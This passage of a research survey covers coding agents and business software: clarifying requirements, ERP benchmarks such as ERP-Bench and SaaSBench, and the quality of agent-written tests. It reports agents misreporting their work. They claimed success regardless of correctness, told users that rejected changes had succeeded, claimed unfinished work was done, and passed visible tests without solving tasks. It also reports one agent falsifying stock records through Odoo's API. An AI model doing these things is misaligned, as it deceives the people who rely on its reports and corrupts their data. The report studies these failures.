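A shop owner may have no opinion about rounding half to even but will know whether a particular receipt looks right. Lahiri uses *intent formalization* to mean automatically translating what a user wants into specifications a computer can check. These specifications range from single example tests, through conditions that every output must satisfy, to complete formal descriptions from which a tool can generate the code.

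TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, works at the simple end:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests for the same request.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs.
3. It shows the user a test with one of these inputs and a proposed output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and keeps the approved tests for later use.

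For the discount, TiCoder could show the basket of three items with a total of £90.05 and ask whether that is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it supports the idea that people can recognise the right behaviour more easily in an example than in code.

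CONTRA applies a similar test to questions. For each candidate question, it has a model write three programs for each of two plausible answers. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give reliably different outputs on at least one input. CONTRA would keep a question about rounding if the inputs included the basket at £33.35, but not if they included only the £120 item. With this method, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the necessary questions instead of 15%, and half of the questions it asked were necessary.

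Both methods depend on the model generating the alternatives. If every candidate program applies the threshold to each item, their outputs match and the user never sees the basket that would expose the mistake.

More complete specifications catch more errors, but people find them harder to judge. Lahiri describes a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated one specification for this program as strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade duplicates, but an empty result always satisfied it. An automatic check found this flaw by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. The check still needs some correct outputs to start from, which come from someone who knows what the user wants.

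### Can a program find the rules by itself?

Many business rules already exist but are scattered, and a model can collect them. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to test AI agents that carry out business operations, such as changing bookings or issuing refunds. In one example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's card. Its instructions required it to identify the user, and the booking tool required a reservation number, but neither required the reservation to belong to that user.

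AgenTest looks for such rules and tests them as follows:

1. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and from the descriptions of its tools. It also infers rules that are usual in that kind of business.
2. The system removes duplicates, along with inferred rules that depend on something the company's data doesn't contain.
3. It splits each remaining rule into separate cases with the form "given these conditions, when the user asks for this, then the agent must do that".
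4. For each case, it sets up suitable data and a simulated user. To test the ownership rule, it gives the user the number of somebody else's reservation.
5. It checks the agent's messages, its actions and the changes to the data against the "then" part.

The third step takes some care because the airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions is true: the booking is less than a day old, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. To test a forbidden cancellation, all four have to be false, not just one.

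Quan and colleagues' tests of airline, retail and telecom agents produced 551 cases. They found violations in 89 cases with one model and 121 with another. About half of the 89 and over a third of the 121 broke rules that were in neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions. Checking only the final data would miss around 60% of the runs with a violation, often because the agent skipped a required confirmation before making an otherwise valid change.

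Two of the researchers judged 88.0% of the 551 cases to be correct. All the cases from tool descriptions were correct, compared with 80.6% of those inferred from general knowledge of the business. Of the 66 incorrect cases, 30 had no support in their source, 19 contradicted the company's documents and 17 left out a condition. One incorrect case forbade duplicate items in an exchange, which the retailer's tool explicitly allows. If a company used these cases as tests without checking them, the tests would reject some correct behaviour.

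No airline or retailer confirmed the rules, so the 88.0% measures only agreement with the documents and with the researchers' judgment of what is reasonable. General knowledge is enough to infer that a shop needs a rounding rule, but not which rule it has chosen.

Rules mined from how existing software behaves can also preserve its mistakes. Older tools monitor a running program and record patterns that always hold, and Lahiri notes that they can't capture intent beyond the behaviour they observe. If the old checkout has wrongly applied the discount item by item for years, a tool that derives rules from its records will turn the mistake into a rule, and the resulting test will reject the corrected code. The instructions for agents in SWE-Clar account for this by describing existing behaviour as "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants.

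### Human developers face the same ambiguity

A human developer given the discount rule would also have to choose a total, and might do so without asking. Loukides quotes the programmer Alan Mellor: "The language is the easy bit. The problem domain is hard." The clarification experiments mainly compare agents with more information to agents with less, so they don't show that people would do better on the same tasks.

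Agents also have some advantages. They can read the whole code base before they ask a question, and they can build something for the client to react to. In SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra's model fees averaged $5.39 per task. The original jobs paid at least $4,000, but the benchmark leaves out work such as deployment, and a third of Astra's attempts failed. With fees that low, the shop could have an agent build one version of the checkout for each reading of the requirement, then compare the receipts. Cheap prototypes are especially useful when people don't know what they want until they see the software.

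Agents will probably get better at asking questions, too. When Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with rewards for asking relevant questions, it found more of the gaps and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between database and software work.

Asking questions takes up the limited attention of the people who can answer them. Fang and colleagues tested an earlier method, ClarifyGPT, with GPT-5-mini. It found 37% of the necessary questions, but about six in seven of the questions it asked were unnecessary. A manager who receives many pointless questions may start approving whatever the agent proposes. An expected total of £90.05 in the test suite would then look like a business decision, even though nobody had thought about it.

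## How well do agents do on business systems when the outcome itself is checked?

An agent can apply a company's rules incorrectly even when the company has settled every detail of them. SWE-bench and its successors are poor evidence about this risk because most of their tasks come from programming tools and libraries, which contain few business rules.

Business systems allow a different kind of check because they record what happened. An ERP (enterprise resource planning) system holds a company's sales, stock, purchasing, finance and staff records. After an agent has handled an order, a checker can look in the database for the right sale, purchase and invoice. This check can pass any method that produces the right records, whereas a hidden test that calls `get_annotation` fails a correct solution that gives the function another name.

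The final records don't show everything, though. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a prepared correct version in 507 business cases, such as returns and requests for system access. In 30 of them, it also checks the agent's reply, because the database can't show whether the reply contained what it should. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) argues that a full assessment covers the outcome, the actions taken, the cost and delay, and compliance with policy, since a good score on one can hide a failure on another.

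In most studies that check outcomes, agents operate business software, for example by entering orders and booking stock. A company that wants an agent to write business software needs different evidence, because the finished program will handle many orders that nobody anticipated when the agent wrote it. The two kinds of work overlap when an agent operates a system by writing scripts.

### Twenty scenarios in a live ERP system

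In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested a coding agent on a fictional company they built in Odoo 19, a widely used ERP system. They filled the system with products, suppliers, price lists and delivery times. The agent had a command line, a login and short examples of five kinds of record, but no full manual. They tested it with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

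In one scenario, one customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days on a budget of $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days on a budget of $9,000. The agent has to decide how to divide the stock, what to manufacture and what to buy. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise purchasing costs and not raise the list price. Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so at that price each chair can cost the company no more than $225.

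When the agent finished, a checker compared the database with a rubric describing the correct final state. The rubric covered whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked related orders and followed the written policies.

On ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Performance broke down when the researchers raised the difficulty to five or more decisions and five or more constraints. At medium difficulty, the agent's plans usually worked but cost more than necessary. In the hardest of the 20 scenarios, it failed to meet the constraints. GPT-5 planned at least as well as Claude but scored lower because it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo. Some of these scenarios would also be hard for a person calculating by hand, and the study did not compare the agents with people.

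One policy told the agent to order only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent's script searched the vendor's name for likely words:

`"American" in vendor.name or "Northern" in vendor.name`

The real list was longer. A rule like this would approve a Toronto firm called American Fasteners and reject an Ohio firm called Lakeside Metals. The agent had understood the policy and its script ran without errors, but the script did not implement the policy. This mistake is also evidence about how agents write software. In a one-off script it spoils one round of purchasing, but in a company's purchasing program it would affect every order until somebody noticed.

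Other mistakes came from how the agent understood the business. When asked to scrap water-damaged circuit boards, it assumed they were in a fridge and searched for a location with that name. It found nothing and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with all the others. In a staff scenario, it ignored a rule that days off must be consecutive.

### Why the agent reported success

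The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to uneven feedback. If a script uses a field name that doesn't exist, Odoo raises an exception, and the agent can read the message and correct the name. If the script orders from a foreign vendor or picks an expensive plan, Odoo records the order without raising an exception, because its built-in checks reject badly formed entries but don't test them against the company's policies.

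The agent's only check on its work was therefore whether Odoo rejected it. Ivanov and colleagues also suspect that training makes the problem worse. Models learn to code in settings where they are rewarded when a script runs and passes its tests, so they may come to treat code that runs as a finished task. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

Newer evidence suggests that clear error messages would not solve the whole problem. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated versions of ten business products, including Salesforce and Slack. In most tasks, the system rejected every change and returned a message that nothing had changed. The models still made false claims about their actions or the records in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Typically, a model told a customer or colleague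 that a rejected change had gone through.

The benchmark sets traps on purpose, so the rate of harmful or false behaviour may be lower in ordinary work. In one task, the agent has to report the status of a support ticket. The ticketing system lists it as solved, but planted Slack messages claim that it was reopened. Sixteen of the 19 models relied on the messages at least once. GPT-6 Astra and Nova Pro had similarly low rates of harmful or false behaviour, but GPT-6 Astra did its task correctly in 88 of 123 runs and Nova Pro in only 30, so task success needs to be scored separately from behaviour.

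A company therefore can't rely on the agent's own report, even when the software has given the agent a clear failure message. A person or another program has to check the records.

### When a task and its checker disagree

A checker can be wrong about the records too. A benchmark task of this kind has an instruction, a starting database, a reference solution and a checker. If people write these parts separately, the parts can describe slightly different tasks. Rana and Ivanov (2026) call this artifact drift in *Anchor*. It can cause both false rejects, like those in SWE-bench, and false accepts. Rana and Ivanov cite a finding that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an earlier benchmark, because the checker accepted empty responses.

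Their method, Anchor, generates all four parts from one source:

1. An expert describes a workflow, including the decisions to make, the rules and the goal, such as spending as little as possible.
2. An engineer turns this description into a constraint program, a set of mathematical conditions that a solver can work through.
3. The system picks numbers for stock, prices, deadlines and so on.
4. The solver finds the best possible plan, or the system discards the numbers because the solver can't produce a valid one.
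5. The system uses the solved program to write the instruction, fill the database, record the reference solution and build the checker.

If the rules require a 28.7% margin, that number goes into both the instruction and the checker, so the two can't easily become inconsistent.

One easy task uses exactly this margin. A company has 27 office sound panels in stock and has to deliver 32 to four customers, with deadlines in six to eight days. Each panel sells for $442.85, and the margin on newly bought panels must be at least 28.7%. Four suppliers make offers:

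| Supplier | Minimum order | Delivery | Price per panel | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 3 | 3 days | $380.63 | 14.0% |
| Priority | 11 | 6 days | $278.72 | 37.1% |
| Freight | 9 | 12 days | $253.30 | 42.8% |
| Bulk | 18 | 18 days | $143.53 | 67.6% |

The two cheapest suppliers deliver too late. Buying the five missing panels from Express would cost $1,903 and meet every deadline, but the margin would be too low. The reference solution is to order 11 panels from Priority for $3,066, even though the company needs only five. If an agent chose Express, only a check of the margin rule would reveal the mistake.

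Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to make ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo. Ten ERP practitioners contributed about 40 hours in total, which produced 29 workflow patterns. Anchor generated the tasks from these patterns in 11 minutes. A checker applies an average of 84 rules to the final database and accepts any plan that follows the rules and matches the best achievable result. It calculates spending from the suppliers' offers, so an agent can't improve its score by typing in a lower price.

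Doing nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the reference solution earned full marks on every one. In 16,159 attempts, no agent followed every rule and also beat the solver's best plan. Such a result would have suggested a flaw in the checker. But if the expert forgets a rule, all four parts will omit it and still agree. Anchor removes drift but leaves what Sion and April call the requirement gap. It also suits only work whose results appear in the database, which excludes negotiation and much managerial judgement.

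### What went wrong on ERP-Bench

Rana and Ivanov tested agents that write scripts, agents that use Odoo's web pages through a browser tool and agents that work from screenshots. Across all three, the agents kept every rule in 25.9% of attempts and reached the best possible result in 17.4%. These averages include some very weak combinations. The agents that wrote scripts did better:

| Model | Kept every rule | Full marks |
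|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 36.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 8.9% |

Agents that followed every rule usually came close to the best plan, averaging 93.4 out of 100 for decision quality. As tasks became harder, the agents mostly failed by breaking explicit rules, not by making poor trade-offs. Ambiguity can't explain much of this rule-breaking, because the instructions state the constraints and goals more fully than most workplace requests do.

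Rana and Ivanov sorted the failed attempts by the kinds of rule they broke. One attempt could break several:

| Kind of failure | Agents writing scripts | Agents using a browser tool |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: goods or parts arrive too late | 68.9% | 87.2% |
| Purchasing: wrong price, quantity, supplier or margin | 42.8% | 89.1% |
| Record-keeping: missing links, unconfirmed orders, wrong invoices | 38.0% | 78.5% |
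| Production plans: missing parts or too little machine capacity | 35.0% | 19.4% |
| Sales orders: missing, incomplete or wrongly priced | 13.1% | 66.0% |

The script-writing agents rarely had trouble entering customer orders, but they struggled to coordinate the later steps. In one attempt, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that the company had to make 64 more units, but it scheduled production before the parts could arrive. It then used Odoo's programming interface to mark the parts as received. Later it cancelled the production orders and created new ones, so the purchase orders referred to production that no longer existed. Each command was valid on its own, but together they produced a false record of the company's stock.

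The newest models in these tables are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their makers have since replaced. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models on 420 office tasks, such as finding the head of a department and switching on that person's out-of-office message. An agent passed a task only if the final database was right and a language model judged that the agent had delivered the expected answer. The best combination of model and agent software, which used Kimi K3, passed 76.4% of the tasks. Across all 124 combinations, the median pass rate was 83.8% for the simplest tasks and 56.6% for the most complex.

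Checking only the database would have made the agents look better. The median rate was 82.6% for a correct database, 74.9% for a correct answer and 67.9% for both. Each task stays within one department, so these results are weak evidence about work that crosses purchasing, production and finance, as ERP-Bench's tasks do. Still, the same drop with complexity appears in all 124 combinations.

### Building thirty business systems from scratch

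In *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, each to build a complete web-based business system, such as an online shop, a billing service or an accounting program, modelled on an existing open-source product. The requirements documents average 4,363 lines. A knowledge base specifies details that the document leaves unclear, such as what should happen when a user deletes a record. The agent has up to three hours per task and no human help.

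The graders run 5,370 checks on the finished systems, in an order based on how the features depend on each other. For a discussion forum, one check creates an administrator, the next creates a topic, and two more reply to the topic and search for it. If the agent's forum can't create a topic, the grader skips the reply and the search. This makes the first fault easier to find than it would be in a long list of failures with the same cause. Skipped checks still count as zero in the score.

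Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had the best score, 20.68%. The same model scored 18.12% in another agent program, OpenHands, and GPT-5.4 scored 10.62% in Claude Code. These scores are average shares of the available points, not the percentage of systems the agent finished.

To find out where the work broke down, Ren and colleagues classified 480 units of it from two agents:

| How far the software got | Share |
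|---|---|
| It never ran stably | 63.5% |
| It responded, but lacked foundations such as working logins or a complete database | 32.1% |
| It ran, but its business logic was incomplete | 3.8% |
| It mostly worked, with one weak area | 0.6% |

The first two rows add up to 95.6%, hence the finding that over 95% of failures came before deep business logic. Some agents stopped early. In OpenHands, for example, GPT-5.4 took an average of 36 steps and about seven minutes. A user could have told it to start the program and keep going. Ren and colleagues expect that the same agents would score higher with a person guiding them.

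### Is business logic the bottleneck?

Ivanov and colleagues see translating business rules into code as a key bottleneck, whereas Ren and colleagues conclude that the main limit is setting up a system and connecting its parts. They differ largely because their agents started from different points. The Odoo agents started with a running system that already had logins, a database and order forms, so most of the mistakes they could still make were in business rules. The SaaSBench agents had to build all of that first, and few got far enough to show whether they could handle a refund or a tax rule.

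SaaSBench therefore shows which obstacle came first, but it doesn't show that the later ones are small. A billing system that never starts gets zero for its invoicing rules, even if the agent wrote them correctly. The knowledge base also contains the answers to many of the questions that make business requirements hard in practice, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could resolve those questions itself.

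Changes to software that already runs are a better test. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents PACE-Bench, a set of 43 such tasks from mature business code bases. Each task starts from a requirements document, and the human-approved change typically covers 1,465 lines in 15 files. A language model reads the agent's code and judges it against a list of 750 expert-checked acceptance criteria. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 95.2% of the time, but nobody runs the software, so this is weaker evidence about outcomes than a database check.

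GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.1 points out of 100 but delivered everything required on only 6 of the 43 tasks. Across the main models, incomplete features and missing connections accounted for 72% of the lost credit. A connection would be missing if, for example, a shop's checkout never called a correct discount function. A test of the function alone would pass, but customers would still pay full price.

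The agents' scores had little to do with the size of a change and more to do with how much they had to infer. The models averaged 75.0 points on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria were only implied in the document, and 56.8 where more than half were. With 43 tasks this is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier experiments in which agents did much worse when they had to find missing requirements themselves.

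*AgentSWE* (2026) comes closer to checking outcomes. It gives coding agents 25 assignments to build other AI agents, then runs the finished products on cases the builders haven't seen. The builders often fitted their work to the example cases. Some delivered code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran, and some claimed to have finished work that their own records showed was unfinished. Giving the builders more examples, an instruction to test and a larger budget changed the scores, but results on unseen cases stayed low.

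An agent building a new system from nothing may still struggle first with installation and basic structure, although the newest models tested in SaaSBench date from the spring of 2026 and later ones may get further. If the agent is adding a discount to a working shop, installation and structure are already in place, and it is more likely to leave out a requirement, fail to connect a part, or write a rule that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

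## Can agents write the tests that check their own code?

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same misreading of a rule into each. Its tests may then fail to catch code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

Suppose a customer of the online shop buys one item at £120 and one at £20. The shop gives 10% off whole orders over £100, so the customer should pay £126. An agent that thinks the rule applies to single items will write code that discounts only the first item and charges £128. If the agent also writes a test for this basket, it will set the expected total to £128, and the test will pass.

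The agent could get £128 by applying its misreading a second time, or by running the code and copying the output. A copied value only records what the code does, so the test will fail if somebody later changes the total by accident, but it can't show that £128 was right. Only a source outside the code can do that, such as a contract, a price list or a person who knows what the shop intended.

### How faulty code misleads the tester

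*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for short benchmark tasks. The researchers kept faulty programs that still passed at least half of the benchmark's tests, and the models then wrote tests for these programs. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

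Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%.

The improvement seems to have come from not seeing the code rather than from starting a new conversation. In another comparison, every model started a new conversation, but some received the faulty code along with the description. Seeing the code lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, about as much as staying in the old conversation did. Removing the description from models that had the code lowered detection by only another 1.9 points. The models apparently relied more on the code than on the description to decide what the program should do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mistake, in which a model assumes a fault is intended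 and writes a test that requires it.

Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not solve the problem. When asked to verify its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests but detected fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. The tests ran similar shares of the code, so the difference in faults detected probably comes from their expected results.

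Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues chose these faults because they were hard to expose, so tests would probably catch a larger share of an agent's everyday mistakes.

### Do agents' tests check anything?

The line of a test that compares the actual result with the expected one is called an assertion. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for assertions in 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents to 2,807 open-source projects. They combined all of a pull request's changes to each test file, which gave 86,156 test patches, and sorted these into eight classes. The examples here are from the shop:

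| Class | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Run the checkout and ignore the total | Weak |
| Existence | There is a total | Weak |
| True or false only | The "discounted" flag is true | Weak |
| Calls only | The checkout called the discount function | Weak |
| Snapshot | The receipt matches a stored copy | Weak |
| Value | The total is £126 | Strong |
| Error, contents or type | A negative quantity causes an error | Strong |
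| Two or more strong kinds | The total is £126, and a negative quantity causes an error | Strong |

In 80.2% of the patches, the added lines contained only weak checks or no checks. A program classified the patches, and its category matched the human label for 86.7% of a sample of 384.

The 80.2% can include tests that do check something. Banik and colleagues saw only the lines that an agent added, so if it changed the setup of an existing test, the patch could count as having no assertion even though the test still had one. A test without an assertion can also detect a crash. New files are better evidence because the patch contains the whole file. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure depends heavily on one agent. All the agents date from between December 2024 and July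 2025.

If a new test doesn't check the total, it can't detect a wrong price. But a strong check can also be wrong. The test that expects £128 would count as strong, because the classification records whether a test compares values, not whether the expected value is correct.

The result also depends on what researchers count. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but counted individual assertions in Python files. The researchers rated about 85% of the agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88% of people's, but they concede that the comparison is invalid because their program missed a common style of Python assertion.

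*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares agента-assisted tests with human work more carefully, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and after allowing for the size of the change, the odds that a test contained a check were 1.71 times as high when an agent helped add it, so weak tests are not unique to agents.

However, the pull requests with agent involvement changed existing tests less often. This could be a problem when a business rule changes, because old tests may need new expected values. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour.

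### Catching later changes

Recent models write good tests for protecting code that already works. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) studied a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks, usually adding tests without being asked. For each test in a sample, Leith undid the code change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed, as it should. Leith found that 96.6% of Claude's tests did, compared with 97.7% of the mostly human-written tests in Django and 95.4% of those in the data library pandas. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) also found that agents' tests caught more deliberately planted faults than human-written tests did.

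The test that expects £128 would count as effective on Leith's measure, because it would fail if the discount were undone and the basket cost £140. A company that has confirmed its software is right can use agents to write tests that keep it that way, but these results don't show that the tests can confirm the software is right in the first place.

When fixing bugs, agents seem to use their own tests more to see what a program does than to check whether it is correct. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. On solved tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, those files contained an average of about 20 print statements and 5 assertions.

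Writing more tests didn't clearly help the agents solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 normally created test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 359 of 500. When told to write tests, it did so on nearly every task and again solved 359, including 27 it had previously failed, but it failed 27 it had previously solved. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks when told not to write new tests, but it also used about half as many input tokens. None of the four models showed a statistically significant change in the number of tasks solved, though a modest benefit from testing remains possible.

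### Do agents notice their own bugs?

An agent might still catch its mistakes by thinking about what could go wrong. Patel, Liao and colleagues tested this in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), using 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request introduced a defect and the second fixed it, typically about three months later. The agent received only the first task. Tests from the first pull request showed whether the agent had completed the task, and tests from the second showed whether its code had the same defect.

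On average, the 11 models solved the original task in 60.7% of cases, but solved it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When five of the models also received a description of the defect and the code that contained it, they fixed it in 91.2% of cases. The same five had avoided it unprompted in only 19.9%. So they could usually write the fix but failed to detect the need for it. All 11 models missed one defect that a single line would have fixed. The program tried to read a sequence of values twice when Python allowed it to be read only once.

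Human developers had made the original mistake in every case, and the projects had merged it, so the people involved would score zero by the same measure. The results therefore don't show that agents are worse than people at avoiding these mistakes. The models did worse on silent defects, which give a wrong answer, such as a wrong discount, without an error message. They avoided 12.5% of these and 18.5% of the others.

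Patel and colleagues then tried two remedies on three models. One was a prompt to consider edge cases and unstated details. The other was a review, in which the agent inspected its finished patch and repaired any problems it found. In each cell, the first figure is the share of original tasks solved, and the second is the share solved without the later defect:

| Model | Normal prompt | Prompt about unstated details | Review of its own patch |
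|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% / 18.4% | 82.5% / 31.6% | 69.8% / 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% / 24.5% | 75.5% / 32.5% | 68.4% / 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% / 17.0% | 44.8% / 13.7% | 57.1% / 18.4% |

The prompt helped the two stronger models with little downside, but it made Sonnet worse on both measures. Self-review helped all three models avoid the later defect but also broke some work that had been correct. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent both solved the task and avoided the defect in 12 more cases, but it passed the original task's tests in 31 fewer. A company that adds a self-review step should rerun its other tests afterwards.

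### Can an agent's tests judge other patches?

Perhaps agents would be better at testing code they didn't write. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 619 tasks from three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, the agent wrote tests based on the issue and the unfixed code. The researchers then ran these tests on the unfixed code, the reference patch and other agents' patches, of which 27,749 were correct and 54,830 incorrect.

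The last column of this table is the share of tasks on which the tests failed the unfixed code, passed the reference patch and judged every other patch correctly:

| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
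| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is a very strict standard, because a task has about 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks that were easy for their models. The first two columns are a better guide to everyday use.

Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 60 are correct. Tests like GPT-5.6 Sol's would accept about 30 of the correct changes and 5 of the wrong ones, so about 87% of the accepted changes would be correct. Tests like Opus 4.8's would accept about 46 correct changes and 10 wrong ones, or 82% correct. A pass from Sol's tests is slightly more trustworthy, but they reject half of the correct changes, and somebody would have to investigate those failures.

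One task concerned a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a global setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the benchmark's official tests had rejected. It also required an error when the list was empty, so it rejected a patch they had accepted. The issue describing the bug mentions neither the order nor an empty list, so it doesn't settle which tests are right. Lu and colleagues used the benchmarks' official tests to label patches as correct or incorrect. They screened out tasks with poor tests, but some of the agents' apparent mistakes may still be errors in the labels.

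Training can improve a model's ability to write tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test writing, which they selected partly by how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of tasks the model completed without a mistake rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and it also got better at fixing bugs.

### Expected results from a written requirement

Unlike most GitHub issues, which describe a fault in a program, a business requirement describes what the program should do. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) ran a small pilot on whether models can turn such requirements into test oracles. They took ten real bugs from Lang, a Java library for handling text, numbers and dates. They wrote a requirement in non-technical language and a reference oracle from each fix.

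Five models then wrote oracles from the requirements. They received the names and types needed to make the code compile, but no source code or examples. Ma and Eisty ran a set of test cases through each oracle and compared its answers with those of their own oracle and of the real program. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare kinds of answer as much weight as common ones:

| Model | Agreement with the reference oracle | Macro-F1 against the reference oracle | Agreement with the program |
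|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 0.82 | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 0.78 | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 0.78 | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 0.59 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 0.56 | 64.4% |

The best model disagreed with the reference on about one case in nine. Every model handled a time zone bug perfectly, but none did well on a bug that required counting digits to choose a number format. Exact numerical rules are common in pricing and tax, so that failure matters more for business software than the average result does.

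The reference oracle agreed with the real program on only 95.8% of cases, even though the people who wrote it had seen the fix. They had also written the requirements and the test cases, so another person's interpretation might have changed the scores. With ten bugs from one library and no rules from a real company, the pilot shows that the method is feasible but gives little evidence of how reliable it would be in business use. The models tested are old, and newer ones may do better.

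### Who should supply the expected result?

Many companies could easily have a separate session write the tests. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest that this helps only if the session has no access to the new code. Somebody still has to give it the names of the functions and the form of their inputs so that the tests can call them. Their experiment is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies. It used short tasks, but the effect appeared in all five models.

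The evidence for using a different model is weaker. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that faults tend to cluster within particular models, which repeat the same faulty reasoning. A second model might avoid some of these faults, but programs that fail on different inputs can still share a cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, and most of these came from the same mistaken approach. A second model also can't determine which reading of the discount the shop prefers. If two models give different expected totals for the same basket, though, the company can see that it needs to choose a reading.

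Writing the tests before the code keeps the code from influencing them. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found that test-first methods made generated web applications more accurate with both agents in its main comparison. In some other runs, however, wrong test verdicts led the agent to repair features that already worked, and it used up its feedback allowance before reaching the real defects. If an agent misreads a requirement when it writes the test, it then writes code to match the misreading. Agents also sometimes pass the tests they can see without solving the task.

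Only a person who knows the business can add information missing from both the code and the requirement. To save time, that person could approve the expected results and leave the rest of the test to the agent. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found that such approval can be unreliable. They showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions about the results. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They also took less time to accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds on average) than to spot the mistake (123 seconds). Model-written explanations didn't improve their accuracy, and incomplete explanations made them more confident.

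Those assertions were general conditions in code, such as "every element of the result appears in both lists". A manager approving expected values would have an easier job, because each value is a single number for a particular basket. Programmers in the study judged assertions containing arithmetic equalities more accurately than other assertions, and the developers who used TiCoder also did better when they could judge concrete examples. Neither study tested managers on business rules. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that people tend to accept an AI system's suggestions, so it may be safer to ask the manager for the total before showing the agent's answer.

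The choice of test baskets matters as much as the manager's approval. The item-by-item code would pass a test using the manager's total of £108 for a single £120 item, but it would fail one using £126 for the basket with the £20 item.

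## Which stronger oracles exist, and what can each of them check?

A manager can confirm the totals for a few baskets, but the shop's checkout will handle thousands that nobody has checked. Several techniques let a computer check outputs without anyone working out the right answers in advance. Regehr, who wants to leave agents no freedom to do a job badly, calls automated checks like these "executable oracles". An ordinary test is the simplest kind, but it is weak because it covers only one input.

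### Checks that pull in opposite directions

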